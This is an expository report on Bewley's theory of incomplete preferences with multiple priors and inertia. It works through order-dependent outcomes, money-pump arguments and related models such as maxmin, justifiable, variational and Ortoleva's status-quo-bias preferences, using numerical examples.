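# Order-dependent outcomes for an agent that trades only when all its priors agree

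## An agent that moves only when all its priors agree

In the standard model of decision theory, an agent facing uncertainty has one probability distribution over the possibilities and picks whatever does best on average. The Yale economist Truman Bewley described an agent that holds several probability distributions at once and gives up its current position only for something that does better under all of them. His description appeared in a 1986 discussion paper, which a journal later published as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002). Each trade the agent accepts becomes its new position, and it judges the next offer against that.

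No series of trades can leave this agent with what it started with, minus a fee. But what it ends up with can depend on the order in which it receives offers, which is called order dependence. If two people each make it one offer, it might end up with something different than if they had made the same offers in the opposite order, even though its beliefs and tastes are the same in both cases.

A state is one way the world may turn out, such as rain tomorrow or no rain. A bet, which economists usually call an "act", is an option that gives the agent a stated amount of utility in each state. Utility measures how much the agent values what it gets. The bet (3, −1), for example, gives 3 units of utility in state 1 and takes away 1 in state 2. A prior is one probability distribution over the states, such as 0.4 for state 1 and 0.6 for state 2. The expected utility of a bet is its average utility,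 weighted by a prior. Under the prior above, (3, −1) has expected utility 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or values them equally. Its preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs, it does neither. For example, someone might be unable to say whether a career in law would be better than one in music, but also not consider them equally good.

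### Risk and uncertainty

Bewley drew on the economist Frank Knight to explain why an agent might hold more than one prior. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for hazards whose chances can be measured and "uncertainty" for those whose chances can't. Champagne makers face risk, because they lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Fire insurance likewise turns the risk to a building into a fixed cost, and the odds for a fair die can be calculated without any statistics. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works faces uncertainty, because his situation is nearly unique and he has no record of similar cases from which to estimate the chance that his judgment is wrong.

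Knight did not draw Bewley's conclusion from this. He thought that the difference has no effect on conduct in an isolated decision. In his view, a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were even, which means the man has one prior. Bewley concedes that it may be unfair to name the theory after Knight.

Bewley's own reason for wanting it has more to do with how rarely people bet. Suppose two people with the same goals and information face the same uncertain problem, and any one prior would single out one best decision. If they decide differently, the standard theory implies that they have different priors and should be willing to bet with each other about the outcome. But people disagree over joint decisions every day and seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. Bewley doubts that this is because each suspects the other of knowing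 something, since people are so fond of their own decisions. Sets of priors would explain why they don't bet. Someone who puts the probability of an event between 0.4 and 0.6 has no bet to make with someone who puts it between 0.5 and 0.7, because the ranges overlap.

### Dropping completeness

Bewley modified Anscombe and Aumann's later version of Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, keeping essentially all its assumptions except completeness. Under these assumptions, the agent prefers more utility to less. If it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z. If it prefers x to y, mixing the same third bet into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference (the independence axiom). It uses known probabilities unchanged. Two more technical assumptions concern continuity and preferences after new information.

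From these assumptions Bewley's Theorem 1 derives a set of priors, Π, such that for any two bets x and y

x ≻ y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every prior π in Π.

Here x ≻ y means that the agent prefers x to y, and E_π[x] is the expected utility of x under the prior π. Under this unanimity rule, the agent prefers one bet to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every prior in the set Π. Any average of two priors in Π is also in Π. If Π contains just one prior, preferences are complete and the rule reduces to the standard theory.

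The proof relies mainly on the independence axiom, which makes the preference between x and y depend only on the difference x − y. The set of bets that the agent prefers to nothing therefore determines all its preferences. This set is convex and contains every positive multiple of each bet in it. Geometrically, it is an open cone. One can form any such cone by making flat cuts through the origin and keeping one side of each, and each cut corresponds to a prior.

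Knight's distinction also appears in this result. All the priors in Π assign the same probability to events whose probability is known, such as the roll of a fair die, so the agent can rank any two bets that depend only on such events. The priors differ only on other events, and Bewley uses the "fatness" of the set to measure how much uncertainty there is.

With two states, the theory can be drawn on a graph with the payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and the payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. One point marks the status quo, meaning what the agent holds or plans to do when an offer arrives. A prior that gives state 1 probability p yields a straight line through that point with slope −p/(1 − p), and every point above the line has higher expected utility than the status quo under that prior. In this and later examples, the set of priors contains every probability of state 1 from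 0.4 to 0.6. Only the two extreme priors matter, and their lines have slopes of −2/3 and −3/2. The agent prefers a point to the status quo if and only if the point lies above both lines.

Suppose the status quo is (0, 0). The bet (3, −1) lies above both lines, with an expected utility of 0.6 under one extreme prior and 1.4 under the other, so the agent takes it. The bet (1, −1) lies between the lines, with an expected utility of −0.2 under one extreme prior and 0.2 under the other. The agent prefers neither this bet nor the status quo, and the two are not equal in value under every prior, so they are incomparable. The points incomparable to the status quo form two wedges, one on either side of it, which widen as the set of priors grows.

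The same wedges show up as a gap between the agent's buying and selling prices. The agent will buy a claim worth 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2 at any price below 0.4, sell it at any price above 0.6, and do neither in between.

### Why the agent also needs inertia

So far nothing determines what the agent does when someone offers it (1, −1) in place of (0, 0). It has no preference between the two, so it could accept or refuse, but it must do one or the other. Without a further rule, its choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, point out that institutions often fill such gaps with a default. For example, a criminal court acquits when guilt is unproven.

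Bewley's default is the status quo. Under his inertia assumption, the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers the alternative to what it has. An agent holding either (0, 0) or (1, −1) therefore turns down the other. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) illustrates choice against a status quo with a patient on an established treatment who hears of a new one. In the simplest form of the assumption, each trade the agent accepts changes the status quo, and the two lines then run through the new holding.

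Bewley regarded the inertia assumption as his real contribution. He acknowledged that Aumann and several statisticians had already worked out the mathematics of incomplete preference, but he had found nobody who openly stated inertia or defended it.

Bewley defends inertia only as "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and he grants that an agent could just as rationally move to something incomparable with its present position. He defines a rational person as one who does the best he can to further his own interests and values, using reason and all available information. On this definition, a person's behaviour has to serve his preferences, but when he has no preference between two options, choosing either is rational. Bewley rejects the rival definition, common in economics, on which every choice reveals a preference. Taken strictly, that definition implies that people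 who act under threats of violence are doing what they want.

Under this position, knowing an agent's preferences is not enough to predict its decisions. Two agents with the same priors and the same menu may choose differently, and then each will stick to its choice. Bewley allows that this may be a defect, since theories ought to explain as much as they can, but he suspects that the indeterminacy is real. The status quo is also not obvious for someone with plans stretching years ahead, and he offers three versions of inertia that differ in how far the agent foresaw the new offer. Unlike status-quo bias, which is people's observed reluctance to give up what they have, none of the three is a claim about psychology.

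### Incomparable is not the same as equal

An agent that keeps (0, 0) when it could have (1, −1) finds the two options incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any bonus added to one, however small, makes that option better. Incomparable options can remain incomparable after a small bonus. Adding 0.1 to both payoffs of (1, −1) gives (1.1, −0.9). Under the prior that gives state 1 a probability of 0.4, its expected utility is still −0.1, so the agent holding (0, 0) still declines. The bonus has to exceed 0.2 before the agent accepts. In the two-state example, the agent is never indifferent between two different bets, because no two of them have the same expected utility under every prior from 0.4 to 0.6.

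Philosophers apply the same test to values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to the 1950s and gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Some philosophers reply that "better" is vague, and that one career may be better, or the two equal, without it being determinate which. That objection is serious when the evidence is an intuition about careers, but it has less force against Bewley's agent, whose incomparable pairs follow by arithmetic from its set of priors.

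Another worry is whether an outside observer could see the difference. Bewley acknowledges that once a person has chosen x over y, they either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. An observer who equates choice with preference will record indifference if they take it and a strict preference for x if they don't, and will never need a third category for options the person can't rank.

Testing the agent from both starting points rules out any complete ranking that ignores its current holding. When it holds (0, 0), it refuses (1.1, −0.9). Had it held (1, −1), it would have refused (0.1, 0.1), which is (0, 0) plus the same bonus. The first refusal would require such a ranking to put (0, 0) at least level with (1.1, −0.9), and so above (1, −1). The second would require it to put (1, −1) at least level with (0.1, 0.1), and so above (0, 0).

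### Ranking everything by its worst case

An agent can have many priors and complete preferences all the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that it work out each bet's expected utility under every prior, keep the lowest figure, and choose the bet whose lowest figure is highest:

x is at least as good as y if and only if min E_π[x] ≥ min E_π[y], with each minimum taken over all π in Π.

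Their starting point was a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on either colour from the first urn to a bet on either colour from the second. No single probability can explain this, since red and black in the second urn cannot both have a chance below one half. The worst-case rule can explain it. If the share of black balls might be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case chance of 0.4, compared with a known chance of 0.5 for the first.

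For Bewley's agent, bets on the two urns are incomparable, so Ellsberg's results neither support nor contradict the theory. Bewley counts this as an advantage of the rival rule, but he argues that the rival cannot reproduce the reluctance to trade that made him want several priors.

Suppose an agent holds (10, 0) and someone offers it (5, 5). Under the worst-case rule, (10, 0) is worth 4 and (5, 5) is worth 5, so the agent switches. It would also keep (5, 5) if it started with it, so its choice does not depend on the status quo. Bewley's agent cannot rank the two and keeps whichever it has, because the expected utility of (10, 0) ranges from 4 to 6 depending on the prior, while that of (5, 5) is always 5.

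The two rules are more closely related than this suggests. In the published version of the paper with the courtroom comparison, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) prove that filling in the gaps in the unanimity rule can produce the worst-case rule, under two conditions. First, the completed ranking must preserve every ranking that unanimity makes. Second, when unanimity does not rank an uncertain bet at least as high as a sure payoff, the agent must regard the sure payoff as at least as good. The sure payoff is thus the default in open cases, as the status quo is for Bewley. They admit that the second condition is demanding, and that many people find it unreasonable to judge a bet by its worst case alone.

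### The money pump

The traditional objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves the agent with its starting option minus a sure loss. In the opening example of Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean who knows this charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has his original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

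Unlike the professor's preferences, which run in a circle, those of Bewley's agent are transitive. The complaint against Bewley's agent concerns the pairs it cannot rank. Imagine an agent with the same priors but without inertia, which accepts any offer that is not worse than what it holds. It starts with (0, 0) and accepts (1, −1), because the two are incomparable. Then someone offers it (−0.1, −0.1) in exchange, which is also incomparable with (1, −1), so it accepts again. It now has 0.1 less than it started with in every state, although it never made a trade that went against its preferences.

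Gustafsson still thinks that an argument of this general kind shows that rationality requires complete preferences. His standard for such an argument is stricter than the dean's trick meets, because the agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance and end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Bewley answers the traditional charge with inertia. The agent holding (0, 0) refuses (1, −1) because it would lose 0.2 on average under one of its priors, so the pump stops at the first trade. A short proof extends this result to chains of any length, provided the agent compares each offer with what it holds at the time.

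## Two bets offered in either order

Suppose the agent holds O = (0, 0) and two strangers each make it one offer. One offers A = (10, −4), which pays 10 in state 1 and takes away 4 in state 2. The other offers B = (−4, 10), the same bet with the states reversed. Each bet would replace whatever the agent holds, so it can't hold both (together they would pay 6 in either state). As before, the agent's priors give state 1 any probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

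Under a prior that gives state 1 probability p, A has expected utility 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4, and B has 10 − 14p. We need to check only the two extreme priors. The table also includes (9, −5), which is A minus 1 in each state, for later use.

| Option | Expected utility if p = 0.4 | Expected utility if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| O = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A = (10, −4) | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| B = (−4, 10) | 4.4 | 1.6 |
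| (9, −5) | 0.6 | 3.4 |

A and B both beat O under every prior, so the agent accepts whichever comes first. If A comes first, switching to B would change the agent's payoffs by (−14, 14), which is worth 2.8 if p = 0.4 and −2.8 if p = 0.6. The two bets are therefore incomparable, and the agent keeps A. If B comes first, the agent keeps B for the same reason.

The agent's beliefs, its utilities and the offers are the same in both cases. But if state 1 occurs, the agent gains 10 after one order and loses 4 after the other. If the offers had been presented together as a menu, the theory would have allowed either choice.

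All this depends on the accepted bet replacing O as the status quo. In his discussion of the two-state graph, Bewley writes that an option the agent accepts by surprise "becomes the new initial point". An agent that kept comparing every offer with O would take A, then B, then (9, −5), because each beats O. These trades would take it from A to A minus 1. Updating the status quo after each accepted offer prevents this, and is also why the order of A and B matters.

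The example works only if the range of priors is neither too narrow nor too wide. With the single prior p = 0.5, A and B are both worth 3, so the agent is indifferent between them. Any wider range centred on 0.5 makes them incomparable. But the agent prefers A to O only if every prior gives state 1 a probability above 4/14, or about 0.29. An agent whose priors ran from 0.25 to 0.75 would refuse both bets and keep O, whatever order they were offered in.

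### Why no series of trades ends in a sure loss

Call the agent's successive holdings x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. It accepts a trade only if the new option has higher expected utility under every prior, so for every π in the set Π

E_π[x₀] < E_π[x₁] < … < E_π[xₙ].

Suppose the last holding were the first one minus a fee c in every state. Its expected utility would be E_π[x₀] − c, which is lower than at the start, but by the chain of inequalities it must be higher. So no such series of trades exists. The argument works for any number of trades, even if the agent doesn't know what offers are coming.

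The guarantee covers only losses that occur in every state. An agent that has moved from O to A still loses 4 if state 2 occurs, and it would have lost nothing by staying at O.

Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, draws from this sort of behaviour the general lesson that agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping what they have unless someone offers them something unambiguously better, even though their sequence of choices can be intransitive. Nobody can make money out of an agent that keeps A when it could have B and, on another day, keeps B when it could have A, though an observer might well call it inconsistent.

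The result holds under a condition weaker than transitivity. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on designing AI systems that let people shut them down, uses a condition called strong acyclicity. It rules out any cycle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. By the essay's first proposition, an agent that satisfies this condition can't be forced into a money pump, even if it never looks beyond its current choice. But the essay's agent may choose either of two incomparable options, so it can still take a loss that its preferences permit but don't require. To avoid such losses, the essay has the agent plan ahead, while Bewley's agent relies on inertia.

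### Where the agent can end up

The results in this part identify exactly which options the agent might finally hold. They follow from the unanimity rule in a few lines, and the proofs are this report's own, not taken from a published paper. The results assume a finite number of offers, each open to the agent whatever it did earlier. A conditional swap, open only to an agent that accepted a particular earlier offer, would break that assumption.

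An option is undominated if the agent prefers no other available option to it. The agent's final holding is always undominated among its starting option and all the offers it has seen. To prove this, call the final holding z and suppose the agent prefers some earlier offer y to z. Let h be the option the agent held when y arrived.

- If it accepted y, every later trade was an improvement on y. So z is either y itself or something the agent prefers to y, and y can't beat z.
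- If it refused y, then z is either h or something the agent prefers to h. Since y beats z, transitivity implies that y beats h too. But in that case the agent would have accepted y.

The starting point can't beat z either, since z is either the starting point or an improvement on it.

The agent can reach every undominated option that it prefers to its starting point, and no others. If such an option is offered first, the agent accepts it and then refuses everything else, because no other offer beats it. The agent can't move to any other option and stay there, because its final holding is always undominated and it moves only by improvements. It remains at the starting point if and only if no offer beats it.

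In the running example, A and B are both undominated and both beat O, so the agent can end with either. Repeating the offers makes no difference, because an agent that holds A will refuse B every time.

The order of the offers is irrelevant only when the agent can end with just one holding. Suppose the offers are (3, −1) and A, the bet from the earlier graph. Switching from (3, −1) to A adds (7, −3), which is worth 1 if p = 0.4 and 3 if p = 0.6, so the agent prefers A and ends with it in either order. If A comes first, the agent accepts it and then refuses (3, −1). If (3, −1) comes first, the agent accepts it and later trades it for A.

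### Offers that close off other offers

Since every trade is an improvement, the agent prefers its final holding to its starting one. Therefore, no series of offers can lead it to a holding it would have refused at the start.

Accepting one bet can make the agent refuse another that it would have accepted at the start, though. On the two-state graph, the two lines move with the agent when it goes from O to A, and the region above them at A lies entirely inside the region above them at O. B is above both lines at O but not at A. The stranger offering B would have to add more than 2.8 to each of B's payoffs before an agent holding A would trade for it.

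Even an offer that the agent later gives up can have this effect. Suppose a third stranger offers (9, −5). The agent prefers this bet to O but never ends with it if A is also offered, because A pays 1 more in each state. The three offers can arrive in six orders.

| Order of offers | Holding after each offer |
|---|---|
| A, B, (9, −5) | A, A, A |
| A, (9, −5), B | A, A, A |
| B, A, (9, −5) | B, B, B |
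| B, (9, −5), A | B, B, B |
| (9, −5), A, B | (9, −5), A, A |
| (9, −5), B, A | (9, −5), (9, −5), A |

In the last row, the agent refuses B because it holds (9, −5), and then trades (9, −5) for A. Without the third stranger, the order "B, then A" would have left the agent with B. If all orders are equally likely, adding the offer of (9, −5) raises the chance that the agent ends with A from one half to two thirds, although (9, −5) is worse than A in every state.

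Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study in general terms how people choose when they meet their options one after another. One example is successive choice, in which the person stores the first option in a "register" and replaces it whenever the next option is good enough. Bewley's agent follows this procedure, replacing the stored option only when all its priors favour the next one. Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, studies the same agent, which goes through a list and keeps the status quo whenever two options are incomparable. He characterises all the patterns of choice that can result and all the preferences that could produce a given pattern.

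Rubinstein and Salant define a condition called partition independence. A person satisfies it if splitting a list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that the people who satisfy it are exactly those who have a complete ranking and break ties by always taking the first, or always the last, of the tied options. Whether they take the first or the last can differ between groups of tied options.

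Bewley's agent fails the condition, which can leave it with a dominated bet. Take the order (9, −5), B, A from the last row of the table, and suppose an assistant screens the last two offers for the agent using the same rule. The assistant takes B first, keeps it when A arrives, and brings B to the agent. The agent can't compare B with (9, −5), which it already holds, so it keeps (9, −5). It misses A, which pays 1 more than (9, −5) in every state. If it had considered all three offers itself, it would have ended with A. So the final holding is guaranteed to be undominated only if the agent compares every offer with what it actually holds at the time.

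Another version of Rubinstein and Salant's procedure models reluctance to switch. Each option x has a utility u(x), and the person adds a bonus s(y) to the option y in the register, so x replaces y only if u(x) > u(y) + s(y). No choice of utilities and bonuses makes this person behave like Bewley's agent. The proof, which is again this report's own, uses A, B and the versions of each that pay 1 less in every state, (9, −5) and (−5, 9).

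The agent would give up (9, −5) for A but not for B. If its choices came from a utility u plus a bonus s for what it already holds, then u(A) would be greater than u(9, −5) + s(9, −5) and u(B) would not, so u(A) > u(B). But the agent would also give up (−5, 9) for B and not for A, so by the same reasoning u(B) > u(A), which is a contradiction. The extra amount the agent requires before it trades depends on the new offer as well as on what it holds. An extra 0.01 in each state is enough to move it from A to a slightly better A, but no improvement under 2.8 in each state will move it from A to B.

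### Ties

Order can also affect which bet a standard agent ends up with. With the single prior p = 0.5, the agent is indifferent between A and B, so if it trades only for something better, it keeps whichever it is offered first. But this doesn't matter to the agent, and any bonus added to one bet, however small, would make it end up with that bet in either order.

An agent with many priors can also face real ties, where two options have the same expected utility under every prior, as with bets on a fair coin. If the agent accepts tied trades, the strict inequalities in the proof become weak, so expected utility never falls but may not rise. The agent might then trade its way back to where it started, but it can't lose anything by doing so, because even a tiny fee breaks the tie and makes it refuse.

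The bet (6, −4) is a borderline case between a tie and an improvement, worth 0 if p = 0.4 and 2 if p = 0.6. (0, 0) is not better under any prior, but the agent refuses the bet because Bewley's rule requires a gain under every prior. Under a more permissive rule, the agent would accept offers that are at least as good under every prior and better under some. That rule is also transitive and protects the agent from the money pump equally well.

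### Rules that accept more

If an agent accepted any offer that was better under at least one prior, rather than under every prior, it could end up worse off in every state. Suppose such an agent holds A and is offered B. It accepts because B is better if p = 0.4 (4.4 against 1.6). It is then offered (9, −5), which is better than B if p = 0.6 (3.4 against 1.6), and it accepts again. It now has A minus 1 in each state. Each trade was an improvement under a different prior, and no single prior favored both.

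Each swap looks 2.8 better under the more favourable prior, so the other party can charge nearly that much for it. The agent can lose 5.4 in every state by swapping A for B and back, and it will then make the same two swaps again.

This rule is closely related to Lehrer and Teper's justifiable preferences, where x is at least as good as y if x has at least as high an expected utility under some prior. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, treat justifiable preferences as the mirror image of Bewley's rule. Bewley's rule is transitive but not complete, while justifiable preferences are complete but not transitive. In the example, B is at least as good as A and (9, −5) is at least as good as B, yet (9, −5) is worse than A under every prior.

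Inertia would rescue an agent with justifiable preferences. Suppose the agent trades only when the offer is at least as good as its holding and its holding is *not* at least as good as the offer. Then no prior can rank the holding equal to or above the offer, so the offer must be better under every prior, which is again Bewley's rule.

Nakamura and Yanagita also study a larger family, generalized Bewley preferences, where inertia isn't always enough. The agent has several sets of priors instead of one, and considers x at least as good as y if every prior in at least one set agrees. With only one set, this is Bewley's rule, and if every set contains just one prior, it is the justifiable rule. Between these two cases, preferences can be both incomplete and intransitive.

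A home-made example shows what can go wrong. Let there be three states and three priors:

- π₁ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)
- π₂ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2)
- π₃ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)

The agent has three sets, each containing two of these priors and all the averages of the two. Agreement within one set is therefore the same as agreement among a majority of the three priors. The agent starts with (0, 0, 0) and receives three offers.

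| Offer | Change in payoffs | Gain under π₁ | Gain under π₂ | Gain under π₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −3) | (1, 1, −3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| (2, −2, −2) | (1, −3, 1) | 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | (−3, 1, 1) | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two of the three priors favour each trade, so the agent strictly prefers each offer to what it holds. It accepts all three offers and loses 1 for certain. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

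Nakamura and Yanagita also study a weak form of transitivity that they call constant-bound transitivity. It requires that, for any sure payoffs x and y and any uncertain bet f, if x is at least as good as f and f is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y. They prove that a generalized Bewley preference satisfies this exactly when every two of its sets have a prior in common. The agent in the table satisfies it, since any two of its sets share one of the three priors. The condition prevents anyone from leading the agent from one sure payoff to a lower one through a single uncertain bet, but not through two, as the pump in the table does.

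The example needs a third state. With only two, each prior would be a single number, and the majority's ranking would always match that of the middle prior. Nakamura and Yanagita prove more generally that, with two states, a generalized Bewley preference that is complete and satisfies constant-bound transitivity always reduces to a single prior.

### A rule that tolerates small losses

Losing transitivity doesn't always expose an agent to a pump. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, works with variational Bewley preferences, a model due to Faro. Here the agent considers some priors more plausible than others, and it forgives an option for doing slightly worse under the less plausible ones. Formally, x is at least as good as y if

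E_π[x] + c(π) ≥ E_π[y] for every prior π,

where c(π) is the loss that the agent will tolerate under π. The tolerance is never negative, and it is zero for at least one prior. Nakamura notes that these preferences are transitive only if they are ordinary Bewley preferences, which is the case when every tolerance is either zero or infinite.

At first sight this ruins the no-pump proof. Each trade may lose up to c(π) under the prior π, and after enough trades the losses could add up to any amount. But they can't add up under a prior whose tolerance is zero. Under that prior expected utility never falls, whereas a sure loss would lower it under every prior. So one prior with no tolerance is enough to protect the agent. (The same priors matter in Nakamura's own problem, which is how a planner should combine many people's preferences. The planner has to ignore someone unless everybody shares a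 prior with zero tolerance.)

The other results above no longer hold for this agent. Suppose the tolerance is 0 at p = 0.5 and rises steadily to 1 at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, and the agent ignores probabilities outside this range. It holds (0, 0), and someone offers it (6, −5). That bet is worth 0.5 if p = 0.5 and −0.6 if p = 0.4. The loss is within the tolerance, so the agent accepts. It is then offered (12, −10) in exchange, which changes its payoffs by the same amounts, so it accepts again. But it would have refused (12, −10) at the start, because that bet is worth −1.2 if p = 0.4. The agent will keep accepting steps of the same size, and each one lowers the value of its position by another 0.6 under the prior p = 0.4.

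Reversing the two offers makes things worse in a different way. The agent refuses (12, −10), accepts (6, −5), and then prefers the (12, −10) it refused. An intermediate offer can therefore make a holding reachable as well as unreachable, and the agent may end up with a holding dominated by an offer it has already seen.

### When tastes or beliefs change between offers

The no-pump proof compares expected utilities at different times, so it assumes that neither the utilities nor the priors have changed in the meantime.

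Changing tastes are the simpler case. Someone who pays 1 to swap tea for coffee in the morning, and another 1 to swap back in the evening, has the tea again and is 2 poorer. This isn't obviously a loss, since they wanted the coffee at the time. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects on these grounds to the common explanation that people hold on to what they have because their preferences change with their possessions. He argues that if the same person with different possessions counts as several different agents, we can't judge whether a decision has made them better or worse off. He points out that fixed preferences can explain the same behaviour. In the running example, one utility scale and one set of priors account both for keeping A and for keeping B.

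Bewley's agent ought to change its beliefs when it learns something, and this does no harm if it updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, report that the unanimity rule is then dynamically consistent, which means the agent prefers x to y after learning that an event has happened if and only if it would have preferred, beforehand, a plan to switch from y to x if the event happened. A trade it accepts after the news therefore also counts as an improvement by its original priors, and the chain of inequalities continues.

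The worst-case rule can fail here, although its preferences are complete. In an example from Bastianello and colleagues, experts know that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has a one-third chance of being low, but not how the remaining two thirds divide between medium and high. Suppose the probabilities of medium and high can each range from 1/6 to 1/2. One bet pays 1 unless sensitivity is medium, and another pays 1 unless it is low. Their worst-case chances of winning are 1/2 and 2/3, respectively, so an agent that holds the first bet will pay 0.1 to swap it for the second.

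Then the agent learns whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both bets pay 1 and the agent has paid 0.1 for nothing. If it isn't, the worst-case chance is now 0.4 for low and 1/3 for medium, so the agent pays another 0.05 to swap back. In every state it ends with its original bet's payoff minus at least 0.1. Bewley's agent would have refused the first swap, because it can't compare the two bets. Bastianello and colleagues fix the worst-case rule by adding priors to the set until such reversals can't occur.

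An agent that doesn't update by Bayes' rule can be made to lose money even if it has a single prior. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, give an example with three states, which the agent initially assigns probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9. It will soon learn whether state 3 is the true one. If it isn't, the agent will give states 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, although by Bayes' rule it should be certain of state 1. The agent values the bet (1, −9, 0) at 0.1 before the news and at 0 afterwards, whatever the news is. A dealer can therefore sell it the bet for 0.05 and buy it back for 0.01. Hellman and Pintér prove that the agent is safe from such a scheme exactly when its initial probabilities are a weighted average of the ones it might hold later.

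An agent's set of priors might also drift for no good reason. The proof still holds if at least one prior belongs to every set the agent uses, because each trade then raises expected utility under that prior. It isn't enough for every two sets to overlap. The three trades in the table of majorities would also pump a Bewley agent that used one of the three pairs of priors at each offer, in the matching order, even though any two of those pairs share a prior.

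If the agent's successive sets of priors are closed and convex, some series of offers leads to a sure loss exactly when the sets have no prior in common. Hellman and Pintér trace the corresponding theorem about people who trade with each other to the separation of convex sets, and the same mathematics applies when the sets belong to one agent at different times.

With two states, a dealer pumps the agent by buying a claim from it at a low price and selling it back at a higher one. While the agent's priors for state 1 range from 0.4 to 0.6, it will sell a claim that pays 10 in state 1 for 6.5. If its priors later range from 0.7 to 0.8, it will buy the claim back for 6.9, losing 0.4 whichever state occurs. The dealer has to guess which way the priors will move, because if they had fallen, the agent would have offered him less than he paid.

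## An agent whose priors are inferred from its status-quo bias

Bewley starts from an agent that can't rank some of its options, and adds inertia to determine what it does in those cases. Ortoleva (2008, published in a journal in 2010), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, instead starts from an agent that can rank any two options, but whose ranking depends on what it currently holds. He assumes that the agent favours what it already holds, and derives a set of priors from that bias.

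Ortoleva's agent also has a ranking of the options for when it holds nothing. Bewley's agent has no such ranking, so when it ends up with B instead of A, we can't tell from the theory whether it did worse. With Ortoleva's ranking, we can compare what the agent ends up with after a sequence of offers with what it would have picked from a menu, and measure the difference.

### One ranking for each status quo

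The theory starts with a family of complete rankings, one for each bet the agent might hold and one for when it has no status quo. An observer could learn most of them by giving the agent different bets to hold, such as (0, 0) on one occasion and A on another, and watching what it chooses.

The agent can always keep what it has, so if it holds (0, 0) and prefers that to both x and y, its choices never reveal how it ranks x against y. Ortoleva stipulates that in this case the agent ranks them as it would with no status quo.

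He imposes five axioms on the family. Three are versions of standard assumptions:

- **Monotonicity.** The agent gives up its holding for anything that is better in every state. If it values two bets equally in each state, it treats them as interchangeable.
- **Continuity.** If the agent would accept every one of a series of offers that come closer and closer to x, it would accept x too.
- **Independence.** As in Bewley's theory, mixing the same third bet into both options changes nothing, but here the axiom covers only decisions about leaving the status quo.

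The remaining two axioms connect the rankings to one another. Under Status Quo Bias, if the agent is willing to move from x to y, or finds y at least as good as x when it holds nothing, then it strictly prefers y to x when it holds y. Becoming the status quo can therefore only help an option. An agent that is indifferent between A and B when it holds nothing will keep whichever one it gets. Ortoleva notes that this is close to Bewley's inertia, but inertia applies to options that the agent can't rank, and this agent can rank everything.

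Under Status Quo Irrelevance, if x and y are both at least as good as the holding, the agent ranks them as it would with no status quo. Ortoleva's example is a person choosing between a French restaurant, an Italian restaurant, and pet food. Even if pet food is the status quo, it shouldn't affect the choice between the restaurants. He admits that the axiom looks less obvious if the status quo is last night's leftovers, since a poor status quo might still make one cuisine more attractive than the other.

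Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, use a similar axiom and raise a similar doubt. Someone with a job in New York might gladly leave it for one in Boston or San Diego, but living in a big East Coast city could still affect which they pick. They also cite an experiment by Masatlioglu and Uler in which between 75% and 85% of subjects satisfied the axiom, depending on the treatment.

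### How the priors come out of the bias

Ortoleva's Theorem 1 derives three things from the axioms: a utility function, a set of priors Π, and a rule that combines a bet's expected utilities under all those priors into a single score. Raising a bet's expected utility under some priors without lowering it under any always raises its score. With no status quo, the agent picks the bet with the highest score. When it holds h, it first looks for bets that dominate h, where g dominates h if

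E_π[g] ≥ E_π[h] for every prior π in Π, and E_π[g] > E_π[h] for at least one.

If no bet dominates h, the agent keeps h. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest score among those that do. (Read literally, Ortoleva's formula would let a bet with a high score beat h without dominating it, but his explanation of the theorem rules this out.)

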